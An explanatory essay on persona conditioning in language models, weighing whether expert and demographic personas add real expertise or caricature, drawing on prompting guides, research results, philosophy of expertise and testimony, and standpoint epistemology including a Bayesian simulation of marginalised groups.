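# Persona Conditioning in Language Models: Expertise or Stereotype

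## How a persona changes what a language model writes

Persona conditioning means giving a language model a description of who is speaking, by prompt or by training, so that it answers as that speaker. A user does this by typing "You are a cardiologist" before a question about chest pain, and a company does it by training a model on thousands of conversations in the voice of a patient tutor. The persona usually changes the response. A response written as a cardiologist may use clinical vocabulary, recommend different tests, or sound more confident. Researchers have reached different answers, for different tasks and models, about whether it also contains more of what a cardiologist knows.

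Persona conditioning is older than today's chatbots. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) describes a dialogue system that learned a numerical code for each speaker in its training data. Speakers who gave similar replies, such as two people who both sounded British, ended up with similar codes. A system without these codes replies like the most common speakers in its data, so if most of them are American, its replies tend to place it in the United States.

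### From next words to an assistant

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the text "The dog jumped over the" might be followed by "fence" with a probability of 0.77, "ledge" with 0.12 and "blanket" with 0.03. The same text always yields the same probabilities, but the output can vary because the software then draws one word from the list, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

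The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting a large body of text. Many kinds of people wrote that text, including textbook authors, novelists and mistaken forum posters. Cues about the writer help with prediction, because a cardiologist and a worried patient would finish the sentence "Chest pain is usually" differently. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model good answers, or reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, trace factual recall to pretraining and tone, format and refusals to post-training. The division is rough, since rewarding checkable answers also raises mathematics scores.

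Most personas are written in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI calls this the developer message, and its models give it priority over the user's message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares the two to a function and its arguments in programming, because the developer's text sets the rules and the user's text supplies the input.

To measure what a persona does, researchers need a no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without a role. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some had no such control. If a doctor persona outscores a toddler persona, researchers can't tell without a baseline whether the doctor persona improved performance or the toddler persona worsened it. The baseline is also less neutral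 than its name suggests. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats the default Assistant as a character and measures how far every other persona shifts the model's internal activity from it. Comparing "a cardiologist" with "no persona" therefore compares two characters, and developers have put a great deal of effort into the second.

Scoring is the other difficulty, because emails and advice, unlike exam questions, have no answer key. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a Qwen model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly report. Without a persona, the email scored 7 out of 10. With a writing persona, the model added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the score rose to 9. The second email may well be better, but nothing in it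 required more knowledge of finance.

### Three kinds of persona

An expert persona names an occupation or a field of knowledge, as in "You are an expert in abstract algebra." A demographic persona names social attributes such as age, race, gender, country or party, as in "You are a 68-year-old woman living in rural Poland." A viewpoint persona names a position or a set of values, regardless of who holds it, as in "You believe that nuclear power should be phased out. Answer as someone who holds that view." Real prompts mix these types, and some fit none of them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed papers whose personas included a devil's advocate and, for a coin-flipping task, a coin.

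The distinction matters because success means something different in each case. A simulated algebra expert should get the algebra right. Simulated Polish pensioners should give the answers that real ones give, with the same disagreements and mistakes. A simulated opponent of nuclear power should give the reasons that thoughtful opponents give, which is a higher standard than matching the average opponent.

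Companies use personas to give their assistants a job and a manner. Social scientists give models demographic personas and ask them survey questions, hoping for a cheap substitute for human respondents. Developers also build teams of agents, which are copies of a model that work or talk together, and use personas to keep them from behaving alike. *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026) reports a small test of this with ten simulated fans in the chat of an online concert. Without personas, every fan posted about 32 messages, the most the set-up allowed. With personas, the averages ranged from 9.2 to 31.8. A fan whose prompt described a "lurker" who speaks up only for a favourite singer went quiet, while a newcomer whose prompt said to "type rarely" still averaged 30.8 messages out of a possible 32. The label for a kind of person had more effect than the direct instruction, which is useful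 to designers. It also means that much of the behaviour came from the model's existing associations with lurkers.

### What the laboratories advise

The companies that sell the models now promise less from roles than they did. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons to assign a role, and offered developers a "virtual domain expert". It illustrated this with two sample answers about a software licence. Without a role, Claude wrote that the agreement "seems standard"; as general counsel of a large technology company, it urged the client not to sign. This is weak evidence that the role improved accuracy, because the second prompt also explained what the software was for and asked for a professional opinion. In one answer the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the other the vendor becomes joint owner. Readers cannot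 check which is right because the contract appears only as a placeholder.

Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and claims more narrowly that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". It now mentions accuracy under a different technique, putting worked examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's advice depends on the audience. For developers, the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the role in one or two sentences at the top of the prompt, and warns against using personality to make up for unclear goals. The newer developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, covers tone, task completion, coding conventions and the intended reader, but does not recommend an expert role. *Prompting* (2025, updated September 2026), a page for ordinary ChatGPT users, still promises "the most accurate and relevant results" to people who specify a role, audience or format. That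 claim does not separate the effects of the three, and the role may contribute little. *Prompt engineering* also still includes a sample prompt that begins "You are a world class web developer".

Google lists the persona as an optional part of a prompt and describes it as a way to influence style and tone. It warns that Gemini 3 models "will sometimes ignore instructions" to stay in their persona.

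### A persona as a shift among speakers

One way to make sense of all this is to picture the model's output as a mixture of the kinds of speaker it met in pretraining. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write the idea down as an integral over hidden personas. With a countable list of speaker types it becomes a sum:

P(answer | question, persona) = Σ over types [ P(type | question, persona) × P(answer | question, type) ]

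The first factor is the weight the model assigns to each type of speaker, given the question and the persona. The second is how likely that type is to give the answer. The formula assumes that the persona affects only the weights, so it changes who is likely to be speaking but not what each type knows.

Suppose specialists answer 80% of a set of questions correctly, lay speakers 50%, and people who call themselves experts without being specialists 60%.

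| Invented case | Specialists | Self-proclaimed experts | Lay speakers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix, no persona | 50% | 0% | 50% | 65% |
| Even mix, then an expert persona | 90% | 0% | 10% | 77% |
| Post-trained model, no persona | 95% | 0% | 5% | 78.5% |
| Post-trained model, well-aimed persona | 97% | 0% | 3% | 79.1% |
| Post-trained model, badly aimed persona | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75.5% |

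In the first model, the persona raises accuracy by twelve points, from 65% to 77% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50). In the second, post-training has already moved nearly all the weight to specialists, so a similar prompt adds only 0.6 points. Even a perfect persona could reach only 80%, the specialists' own score, because changing the weights on the speakers does not change what any of them knows. An expert persona can also lower accuracy, as the last row shows. People who claim expertise on the internet do not always have it, and "You are a world-class expert" may resemble the writing of non-specialists more than that of specialists. In that case, accuracy falls three points below the model's score without a persona.

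Naming a character can be a poor way to change what a model writes. Choi and Li tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, on 99 personas such as "agreeableness" and "narcissism". For each one, the model had to accept statements typical of the trait and reject the opposite ones. With no persona, it matched the trait 65.5% of the time. When the prompt only named the persona, the figure dropped to 53.9%, close to guessing. A one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%, and three example statements raised it to 88.1%. Choi and Li chose examples to which a copy of the model trained on the persona assigned much higher probability than the original model did. Their test can't distinguish a convincing narcissist from a caricature, because both would pass equally easily.

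Post-training can weaken a persona's effect by a route that the same mathematics describes. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of post-training in which a program checks each final answer and the model gets a reward when it is right. They split an answer into a style and a line of reasoning, and let the persona affect only the choice of style. In their model, training then multiplies the weight of each style by

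1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

where μ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer on that question, and β sets how firmly training ties the model to its earlier behaviour. Put in the invented figures for a single question, with e^(1/β) equal to 10. The specialist style gets a factor of 8.2 and the lay style 5.5, so an even mix becomes roughly 60 to 40. Correct reasoning gains weight within each style as well: specialists rise from 80% to about 98%, and lay speakers from 50% to about 91%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 7, and with it most of what a persona could win or lose.

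Released models loosely fit the pattern. On two sets of mathematics problems, Oh and colleagues divided each model's worst score under any of 16 personas by its best. Scores varied less across personas for Qwen3 models, which were trained with verifiable rewards or trained to copy larger models that were, than for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. These families differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Steadier models may also play personas less convincingly. When both models solved problems as a kindergartener, DeepSeek-v3.2, acting as judge, rated Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of pairs, and the reverse in 33%. No children took part, so this result relies on DeepSeek's ratings of what seems childlike.

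The mixture is a simplification. Nobody has found a distinct set of speakers inside a model, and a persona may affect the output in ways the formula leaves out. Hu and colleagues, who found that expert personas can lower accuracy on exam questions, suggest that the extra text pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Other researchers extend the idea to post-training. In their persona selection model, post-training selects one character from the many the model learned in pretraining.

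### Expertise, caricature and flattening

A persona brings expertise if it improves the model's answers in the ways a real expert would. More of the answers are correct. When a question has no single right answer, the response shows better judgement by giving weight to the considerations that matter and including a request for any missing fact that would change the advice. The answers also indicate where they may be unreliable. This includes calibration, which is how closely stated or computed confidence matches how often the answers are correct. A persona makes the model worse if it makes every answer sound certain without improving accuracy.

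Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements for how a persona should affect a model's performance. A model given an expert persona should do at least as well as it does without a persona. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should not affect performance. Relevant details should change performance in the expected order, so that a graduate persona outscores one who left school early. The third requirement is the most debatable, because a model can satisfy it by acting out a crude stereotype of uneducated people.

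Caricature is a portrayal that exaggerates what distinguishes a role or group from others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of farmers and 45% of city dwellers support a subsidy. If a model's farmer personas support it 95% of the time and its city personas 10%, the model has widened a 15-point gap to 85 points. It has also over-determined the answer, meaning that a social attribute predicts the answer better among its personas than among real people. If the two groups are the same size, guessing "yes" for every farmer and "no" for every city dweller would be correct for 57.5% of the real people and 92.5% of the simulated ones.

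Flattening means portraying a group as less varied than it is. It can occur even when the average is correct. For example, if real farmers' answers are spread across a five-point scale with a mean of 3, and every simulated farmer answers 3, the simulation matches the mean but shows none of the farmers' disagreement.

Expert personas can have the same faults. A lawyer persona may exaggerate caution by finding a critical risk in every clause, and ten simulated doctors may all reason alike, which makes them a poor substitute for a second opinion. The same answer can also show both expertise and caricature. For example, a model playing a surgeon may get the diagnosis right but recommend an operation that most surgeons would advise against. A persona that scores higher than the no-persona baseline may therefore still be a caricature, and ruling that out requires comparing the model's answers with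 those of real surgeons.

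## What makes someone an expert and why others may trust them

Few patients could make that comparison, because judging a surgeon's answer requires much of a surgeon's knowledge. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Modern work on that question covers what expertise consists of and what evidence an outsider can have of it. Both matter for a model that a user has told to be an expert.

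### Why laypeople defer

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could perhaps check any one of these, given enough time and training, but not all of them. If such beliefs are still reasonable, it is because a layperson, B, has good grounds for thinking that an expert, A, has good grounds for accepting some claim, p. B's reasons show that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals can be long, as when a family doctor vouches for a cardiologist who relies on someone else's drug trial, but it has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

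Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson may object to an expert's claim, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether the objection is good. The main exception is an objection based on signs that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

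A model that answers as a cardiologist has examined no patients. Its training text includes reports by people who have, so its answer may still rest on real evidence, but the reader cannot trace it to a source. The answer can sound equally confident whether it is based on a textbook or a mistaken forum post. Assigning the role adds no evidence, because the user who typed it did no research either. If the model searches for studies and cites them, the reader can trace some of its claims to the people who did the work.

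### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In later work, Hardwig called the layperson's trust blind. Goldman (2001) disagrees in *Experts*, which defines an expert in a field as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Goldman (2018) proposed another definition, based on what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. A large model can produce many true statements about cardiology, whether or not they reflect beliefs, so it may meet much of the 2001 definition before anyone assigns it a role.

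Goldman then imagines a novice who has to choose between two rival experts. The novice might look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their appraisals and credentials, their interests and biases, or their track records.

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually cannot check the premises. They can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first has a better command of the subject. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models also produce such replies on every subject, with or without an assigned persona.

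Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show that a model's answers can be fluent but badly wrong. They gave GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, a repository for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. They did this once for the fine-structure constant, a number important in quantum theory, and once for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime. The two physicists on the team chose the questions and marked the answers out of ten. On whether gravitational waves exist, ordinary GPT-5.1 got 7 and 9. The altered version, which denied that they are ripples in spacetime, got 1 and 0. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and Collins and colleagues see no reason why non-specialists would find them unconvincing, though they did not test this. Their intervention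 was also much stronger than giving a model a job title.

Agreement among experts can count for less than it seems. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim H, and then expert Y asserts it too. The novice should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

Y's contribution is the ratio on the right. If Y follows X just as readily when H is false as when it is true, that ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and gives the example of a guru's disciples.

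The same mathematics applies when a user asks one model a question as a cardiologist, a surgeon and a pharmacist, and is reassured when they all agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that H has a prior probability of 50%, and that the cardiologist persona answers "yes" 80% of the time if H is true and 20% if it is false. Its "yes" raises the probability of H to 80%. An independent and equally reliable "yes" from the surgeon would raise it to 94%. But if the surgeon persona repeats the cardiologist's "yes" 95% of the time when H is true and 90% when it is false, the probability reaches only 80.9%. Personas of one model share weights and training text, so a good deal of their agreement is probably this kind of repetition.

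Goldman treats credentials, too, as a form of agreement. An examining board certifies people who have convinced it that they have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The prompt "You are a board-certified cardiologist" reads like a credential, but the user wrote it and could give it to a poor model as easily as to a good one. A closer equivalent would be an appraisal by cardiologists who have read the model's answers.

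Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors. The companies that train and deploy a model also have interests, and training it on answers people prefer can bias it towards answers that please them. A role may add another bias, since a company's lawyer is supposed to take the company's side. A discipline can also be biased by leaving out some viewpoints, including knowledge from lived experience, and a persona of its typical member would then leave them out too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. In professions where this is true, even a perfect imitation of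 an expert would improve a model's answers little.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people today cannot say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right before the answers are obvious must have a special way of knowing. Likewise, a car owner who cannot diagnose the engine can see that it runs again after the repair. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether these methods reliably leave novices with better-justified judgements. The methods can at least be applied to machines, since a model can build a track record by answering questions whose answers become known later. That record applies only to that model, with that prompt, on that kind of question. Prompting a model to write as a cardiologist does not give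 it the track record of real cardiologists.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologist Harry Collins defines expertise by membership of a group. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he says that anyone who wants to know what counts as secure knowledge in a field has to join the specialists' conversation. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field as its practitioners do without being able to do the work. Peer reviewers, managers of technical projects and coaches who never played the sport all rely on interactional expertise.

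*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example of how demanding interactional expertise is. In 2000 Collins, who is not a physicist, argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the project needed, so the team only had to build the same thing four kilometres long. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the large detectors would depend on. It had not, so Collins asked whether the new set-up could have noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, though he considered this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one. Collins later told his readers that if they had followed Barish's argument but could not think of what to ask next, they had less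 interactional expertise than Collins did, even if they felt they understood the science well.

To test for this ability, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group types questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell which is which. In experiments that began in 2004, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note just from hearing it, pretended to have it. Cardiff University's *Publications* reports that judges could not tell the colour-blind from people who see colours, but could identify the pretenders who lacked perfect pitch. Both groups of pretenders lacked the perception in question, so its absence cannot explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that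 colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas few people have spent much time with the rare people who have perfect pitch.

Collins took the test himself after nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. A panel of physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real colleague. *Nature* reported in July 2006 that seven of the nine judges could not decide and that the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The conditions helped him, because the organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked who had supervised his doctorate, and editors removed obvious signs of style from the answers.

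Critics have found the categories loose. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), calls the distinction fruitful but finds substantial inconsistencies in how Collins and Evans use it. Selinger and Mix, in *On interactional expertise*, object that a category broad enough to include activists, journalists and science administrators loses much of its value. A reviewer in American Scientist complains that the theory does not help a juror or a patient decide which experts to trust.

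### Fluency learned from text

Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has learned to talk about a field but not to practise it can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins denies that this covers computers, although language models might seem to be the purest interactional experts because they are pretrained only on language. By language he means taking part in a community's conversation, and he has argued since the 1990s that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot grow into a community in this way.

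Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, develop the argument for language models. They argue that new science is mainly worked out in conversation within small groups, and that much of it is never written down. In an earlier study, Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists an article by a university professor who rejected the standard design of detectors. One of them remarked that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper", but none chose to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, its contributors mostly cited one another, and attacks on relativity of this sort were long out of date. Most of that knowledge is about the community rather than the physics, and an outsider would have found few clues to it in the article.

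In a small test of how language models handle specialist questions, Collins and colleagues asked a panel of models to write up an invented LIGO discovery for a physics journal. The discovery was a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect a system with such a heavy black hole, because the frequency of its signal would be too low. The prompt asked for an article and presented the discovery as a fact, so a model may have known the relevant physics without using it.

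Collins and Thorne's wider argument is harder to test. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors. Models succeeded a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute this to changes in what people had written about the problem, or to corrections made by hand, and not to better reasoning. They then found that models and people gave very different answers to a new variant they wrote, and they expect the models to catch up for the same reasons. Because their explanation covers both the failure and the later success, it can only be tested on problems that nobody has discussed in writing. It also leaves out post-training in which a program rewards correct answers, which can improve a model on problems without any new human writing about them. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to research where methods and assumptions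 are fully settled. Their case is more convincing for ongoing disputes, where much of the skill is knowing whom to take seriously.

### Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers call it testimony when people learn something from being told it, and some deny that a machine can tell anyone anything. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that a speaker vouches for a claim and accepts responsibility for its truth, and that this assurance is part of the hearer's reason to believe it, in addition to any evidence the speaker supplies. A doctor who gives careless advice may lose a licence. A model playing a doctor can produce the words "I assure you", but only the people who built the model, deployed it or wrote the prompt could answer for them. On this view, an expert role is misleading in itself, because the model uses the wording of a professional's promise when no professional has made one.

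Other philosophers care more about whether the statement is reliable. Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because the job requires it. The pupils come to know things about evolution that their teacher does not believe. For Lackey, the statements have to be reliable and the hearers need some reason to trust them, but the speaker does not have to believe them. Lackey wrote about human speakers, but the teacher's position is close to that of a persona, whose answers could be reliable even if the model has no convictions.

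Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), take a middle position. They call a machine's output "quasi-testimony" when designers have made it resemble human testimony and it follows norms modelled on those for human speakers. They also describe several differences between machines and people, one being that machines' statements follow a script and stay within a narrow context. That is no longer true of current chatbots, which can move from cardiology to contract law within one conversation. Another difference, that human testimony comes from a being with moral worth, does not depend on how capable the machine is.

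Whether a model's output counts as testimony affects whether readers need evidence before trusting it. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others present to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. If a model's output is not testimony, this default may not apply, and readers would need to check the model's reliability first, as they would with a thermometer. Even if the default does apply, facts about the source can cancel it. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic, then looking up to find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a user who types "You are a cardiologist" knows that the model did not attend medical school, which could cancel the default.

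### What a role can change

Suppose someone mentions a headache to a doctor at a dinner party and gets a casual reply. If they add "What would you say if I were your patient?", the doctor learns no new medicine, but may now ask about medication and recent falls. An accountant asked the same question can only imitate a doctor. Goldman's definition helps explain the difference because it includes both a fund of knowledge and the skill of applying it. A sentence in a prompt does not alter a model's weights, so it adds nothing to the fund, but it can affect which parts the model uses. For example, a model that writes up the invented LIGO discovery without comment might object to the impossible neutron star when asked to act as a sceptical referee. Part of that improvement would come from the instruction to look for errors, which a user could give without mentioning a role.

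An expert role may also do little to improve a model's answers, because a question full of cardiac terms already indicates what kind of answer it needs, and post-training has already pushed the model towards careful, informed replies. The role may also change the signs by which people recognise expertise. If it adds technical vocabulary and confidence to every answer, right or wrong, novices lose some of the few clues they have for judging answers, and judges who reward an expert tone will record an improvement that is not there. A role can improve answers, but the evidence that it has must come from how the model performs in that role.

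### Tests of an expert persona

Researchers can separate a model's knowledge from its use of that knowledge by sampling many answers to each question, with and without a role. If the correct answer appears in 30 of 100 attempts without the role and 60 of 100 with it, the role has probably helped the model use knowledge it already had. It would be more surprising if an answer that never appeared in several hundred attempts became common once the model was told it was a cardiologist. Researchers can also test an equally grand title from the wrong field. If "You are a leading botanist" improves answers about heart disease as much as the cardiologist role does, the improvement does not come from cardiologists' knowledge, and a plain request for care might work as well.

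To establish a track record, researchers should ask questions whose answers are not yet public, such as the results of ongoing trials, and keep the model and prompt fixed throughout. To find out whether several personas provide separate opinions, researchers can compare how often the personas give the same wrong answer with how often different human specialists do.

The imitation game would also work well for testing a model's expert role. Practising specialists would put questions to a colleague, to the model with its role and to the model without one. They would judge the answers both as written and after an editor had removed differences in style. If the role helps only before editing, it has given the model only an expert's style. The questions have to be new, so the argument between Collins and Barish would be a poor choice because its transcript is on the internet. A harder version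 would test the skill that the physicists showed with the professor's article. The model would get recent papers, some sound and some fringe, all in good scientific style and without the authors' names or journals, and would have to say which ones deserve a specialist's time. Specialists should sort the same papers for comparison, since they too would lose some of the clues they normally rely on.

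## What standpoint epistemology says about knowing from a social position

Standpoint epistemology, a school of thought in philosophy and sociology, is about what people can know because of their position in society. Doctors and physicists, by contrast, get their professional knowledge from training and from working with colleagues. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of a contractor hired to make a city block accessible to disabled people. The contractor is the official expert, but a person with a disability may know better what the block needs. Someone who tells a language model "You are a wheelchair user" may hope to get some of that knowledge without asking a person who uses a wheelchair.

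The theory grew out of Marx's idea that workers can understand capitalism in a way that factory owners cannot. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended it to women in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983, reprinted 2020). She starts from the division of labour between the sexes, including women's work as mothers, and argues that a feminist account of society can begin there. The philosopher Sandra Harding turned this into advice that researchers should take their questions from the lives of people with little power. She asks, for example, whether nature or culture is the reason so many women come home from their job to a second day's work.

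### Position, standpoint and advantage

Standpoint theorists usually combine three claims. One, the situated knowledge thesis, is that people's social position affects what they experience, and therefore what they know. For example, city dwellers move through a crowded station more easily than visitors because they have years of practice. Few people would dispute this thesis, which gives no special importance to being poor or oppressed.

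According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding of how society works that people have to work for, usually together. Suppose a woman notices that her manager's jokes make her uncomfortable. Her position has taught her something, but she does not yet have a standpoint. She moves towards one when she talks with other women in the office and they work out that he jokes this way only with junior staff and that those who object get worse projects.

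The remaining claim is that people with less power may know some things better than people with more. Wylie (2003) calls this the inversion thesis in *Why Standpoint Matters*. A cleaner often knows far more about her employers than they know about her. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) builds on cases like this in *Learning from the Outsider Within*. In 1940 almost 60% of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers, who saw white families up close without ever belonging to them. Judith Rollins took such a job to study it. Once, as she ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there, and they showed no sign of noticing when she took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes.

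Wylie's main example is Blanche, the housekeeper in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who solves a murder in the rich white family she works for. The family talks freely in front of her, so she hears things the investigators do not. She can check what she hears with other people in the Black community, and she has become good at judging her employers because her living depends on it. Wylie points out that the advantage of such a position has limits. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border may know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but not why the company moved there from West Virginia. To find that out, they would need information and education that poor people often cannot get.

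### Toole's comparison with expertise

Toole distinguishes the advantages of a social position from the privilege of a standpoint, which earlier writers often conflated. A person has an epistemic advantage, meaning an advantage in knowledge, if they have more relevant evidence or use the evidence more competently. Toole explains this with an example from the philosophy of disagreement, in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If both have seen the bill and are equally good at sums, neither is more likely to be right. If one has drunk too much wine, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other has an epistemic advantage. Oppression can provide both more evidence and more competence. People who experience sexism have more evidence of it, and people at the mercy of others get a lot of practice at predicting what those others will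 think.

A standpoint takes more than this, and Toole compares reaching one to an expert's training. In consciousness-raising, people meet in groups, look for patterns in what has happened to them and develop concepts to describe those patterns. Someone who has learned the concept of colorism, or prejudice in favour of lighter skin, may notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Similarly, a doctor may see signs of high blood pressure in a file where the patient sees only panic attacks. Like Goldman's expert, a person with a standpoint knows more and is more skilled at applying that knowledge.

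On Toole's account, being marginalised is necessary for some of the advantages of a social position, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint. For example, a man who never experiences sexism can collect evidence of it by listening and watching, and can train himself to interpret it.

The comparison's weak point is that experts have track records. Toole holds that consciousness-raising is both necessary and sufficient for the privileged kind of knowledge, but people who meet to discuss their experiences can also talk one another into mistakes. The claim is true by definition if only groups that reach true conclusions count as having raised their consciousness, and false if every group that meets this way counts. Toole does not offer a way to tell who has achieved a standpoint, but gives as a good case the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists whose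 1977 statement criticised both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist one.

### Wu's model of a group that others ignore

*Epistemic advantage on the margin* (Wu, 2022) explains the inversion thesis without appealing to lived experience or consciousness-raising. Wu simulated a community in which one group ignores what the other reports, and found that the ignored group learns the truth more often. The paper is also the first chapter of Wu's dissertation (2023).

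The simulated people, or agents, have to find out which of two options works better. They could be doctors comparing an established drug, A, with a new one, B. They all know that A works half the time. They also know that B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, but not which. In fact B is better. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence that this is so, and then every round has the same steps:

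1. Agents who are more than 50% confident in B try it a fixed number of times. The others use A.
2. All the agents report their results.
3. Marginalised agents update their confidence on everyone's results. Dominant agents use only the results from their own group.

The updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose that B works 60% of the time if it is the better drug and 40% if it is the worse one. An agent who is 70% confident in B and sees it work once becomes 78% confident:

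(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

Agents learn nothing about B from trying A, because A works half the time whether B is better or worse. Agents who have wrongly given up on B can therefore discover their mistake only if someone they listen to is still trying it.

A run can end with everyone more than 99% confident in B, or with everyone at 50% or below and nobody testing it. It can also end in a split, in which the marginalised agents have found the truth and the dominant agents have stopped testing B. The opposite split cannot last, because the marginalised agents would keep hearing about the dominant agents' successes with B and eventually return to it. The marginalised group therefore learns the truth whenever the dominant group does, and sometimes when the dominant group does not.

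Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 agents. Except on the easiest problems, the marginalised agents also did better than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone, even though they took in just as many reports. This is because dominant agents hear fewer reports, so they are slower to abandon B after an unlucky start, and the marginalised agents learn from the extra tests. For example, suppose the percentages are the same as before and two agents each start out 65% confident in B, try it once and see it fail. An agent who counts only one failure drops to 55% and keeps testing, while an agent who counts both drops to 45% and stops.

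By ignoring outsiders' reports, the dominant group learned the truth less often than it would have if everyone had listened. The community as a whole also learned it less often, and more slowly. Wu also tried versions in which agents had more contact with their own group. The marginalised agents still found the truth more often, even when they had fewer contacts than the dominant agents, though they could take longer. When dominant agents gave outsiders' reports less weight but did not ignore them, both groups always ended up with the same belief, and the marginalised agents' only advantage was that they reached the truth sooner.

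The marginalised group's advantage depends on seeing the dominant group's results. If neither group hears from the other, the marginalised group may learn less well, particularly if it is small. Wu's dissertation also shows that scientists who keep their results secret while reading everyone else's gain the same kind of advantage. A drug company with private data could therefore benefit without being marginalised. The model shows one way the inversion thesis could be true, but the advantage comes from who sees whose results, and powerful groups can arrange that for themselves.

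### Essentialism, excuses and deference

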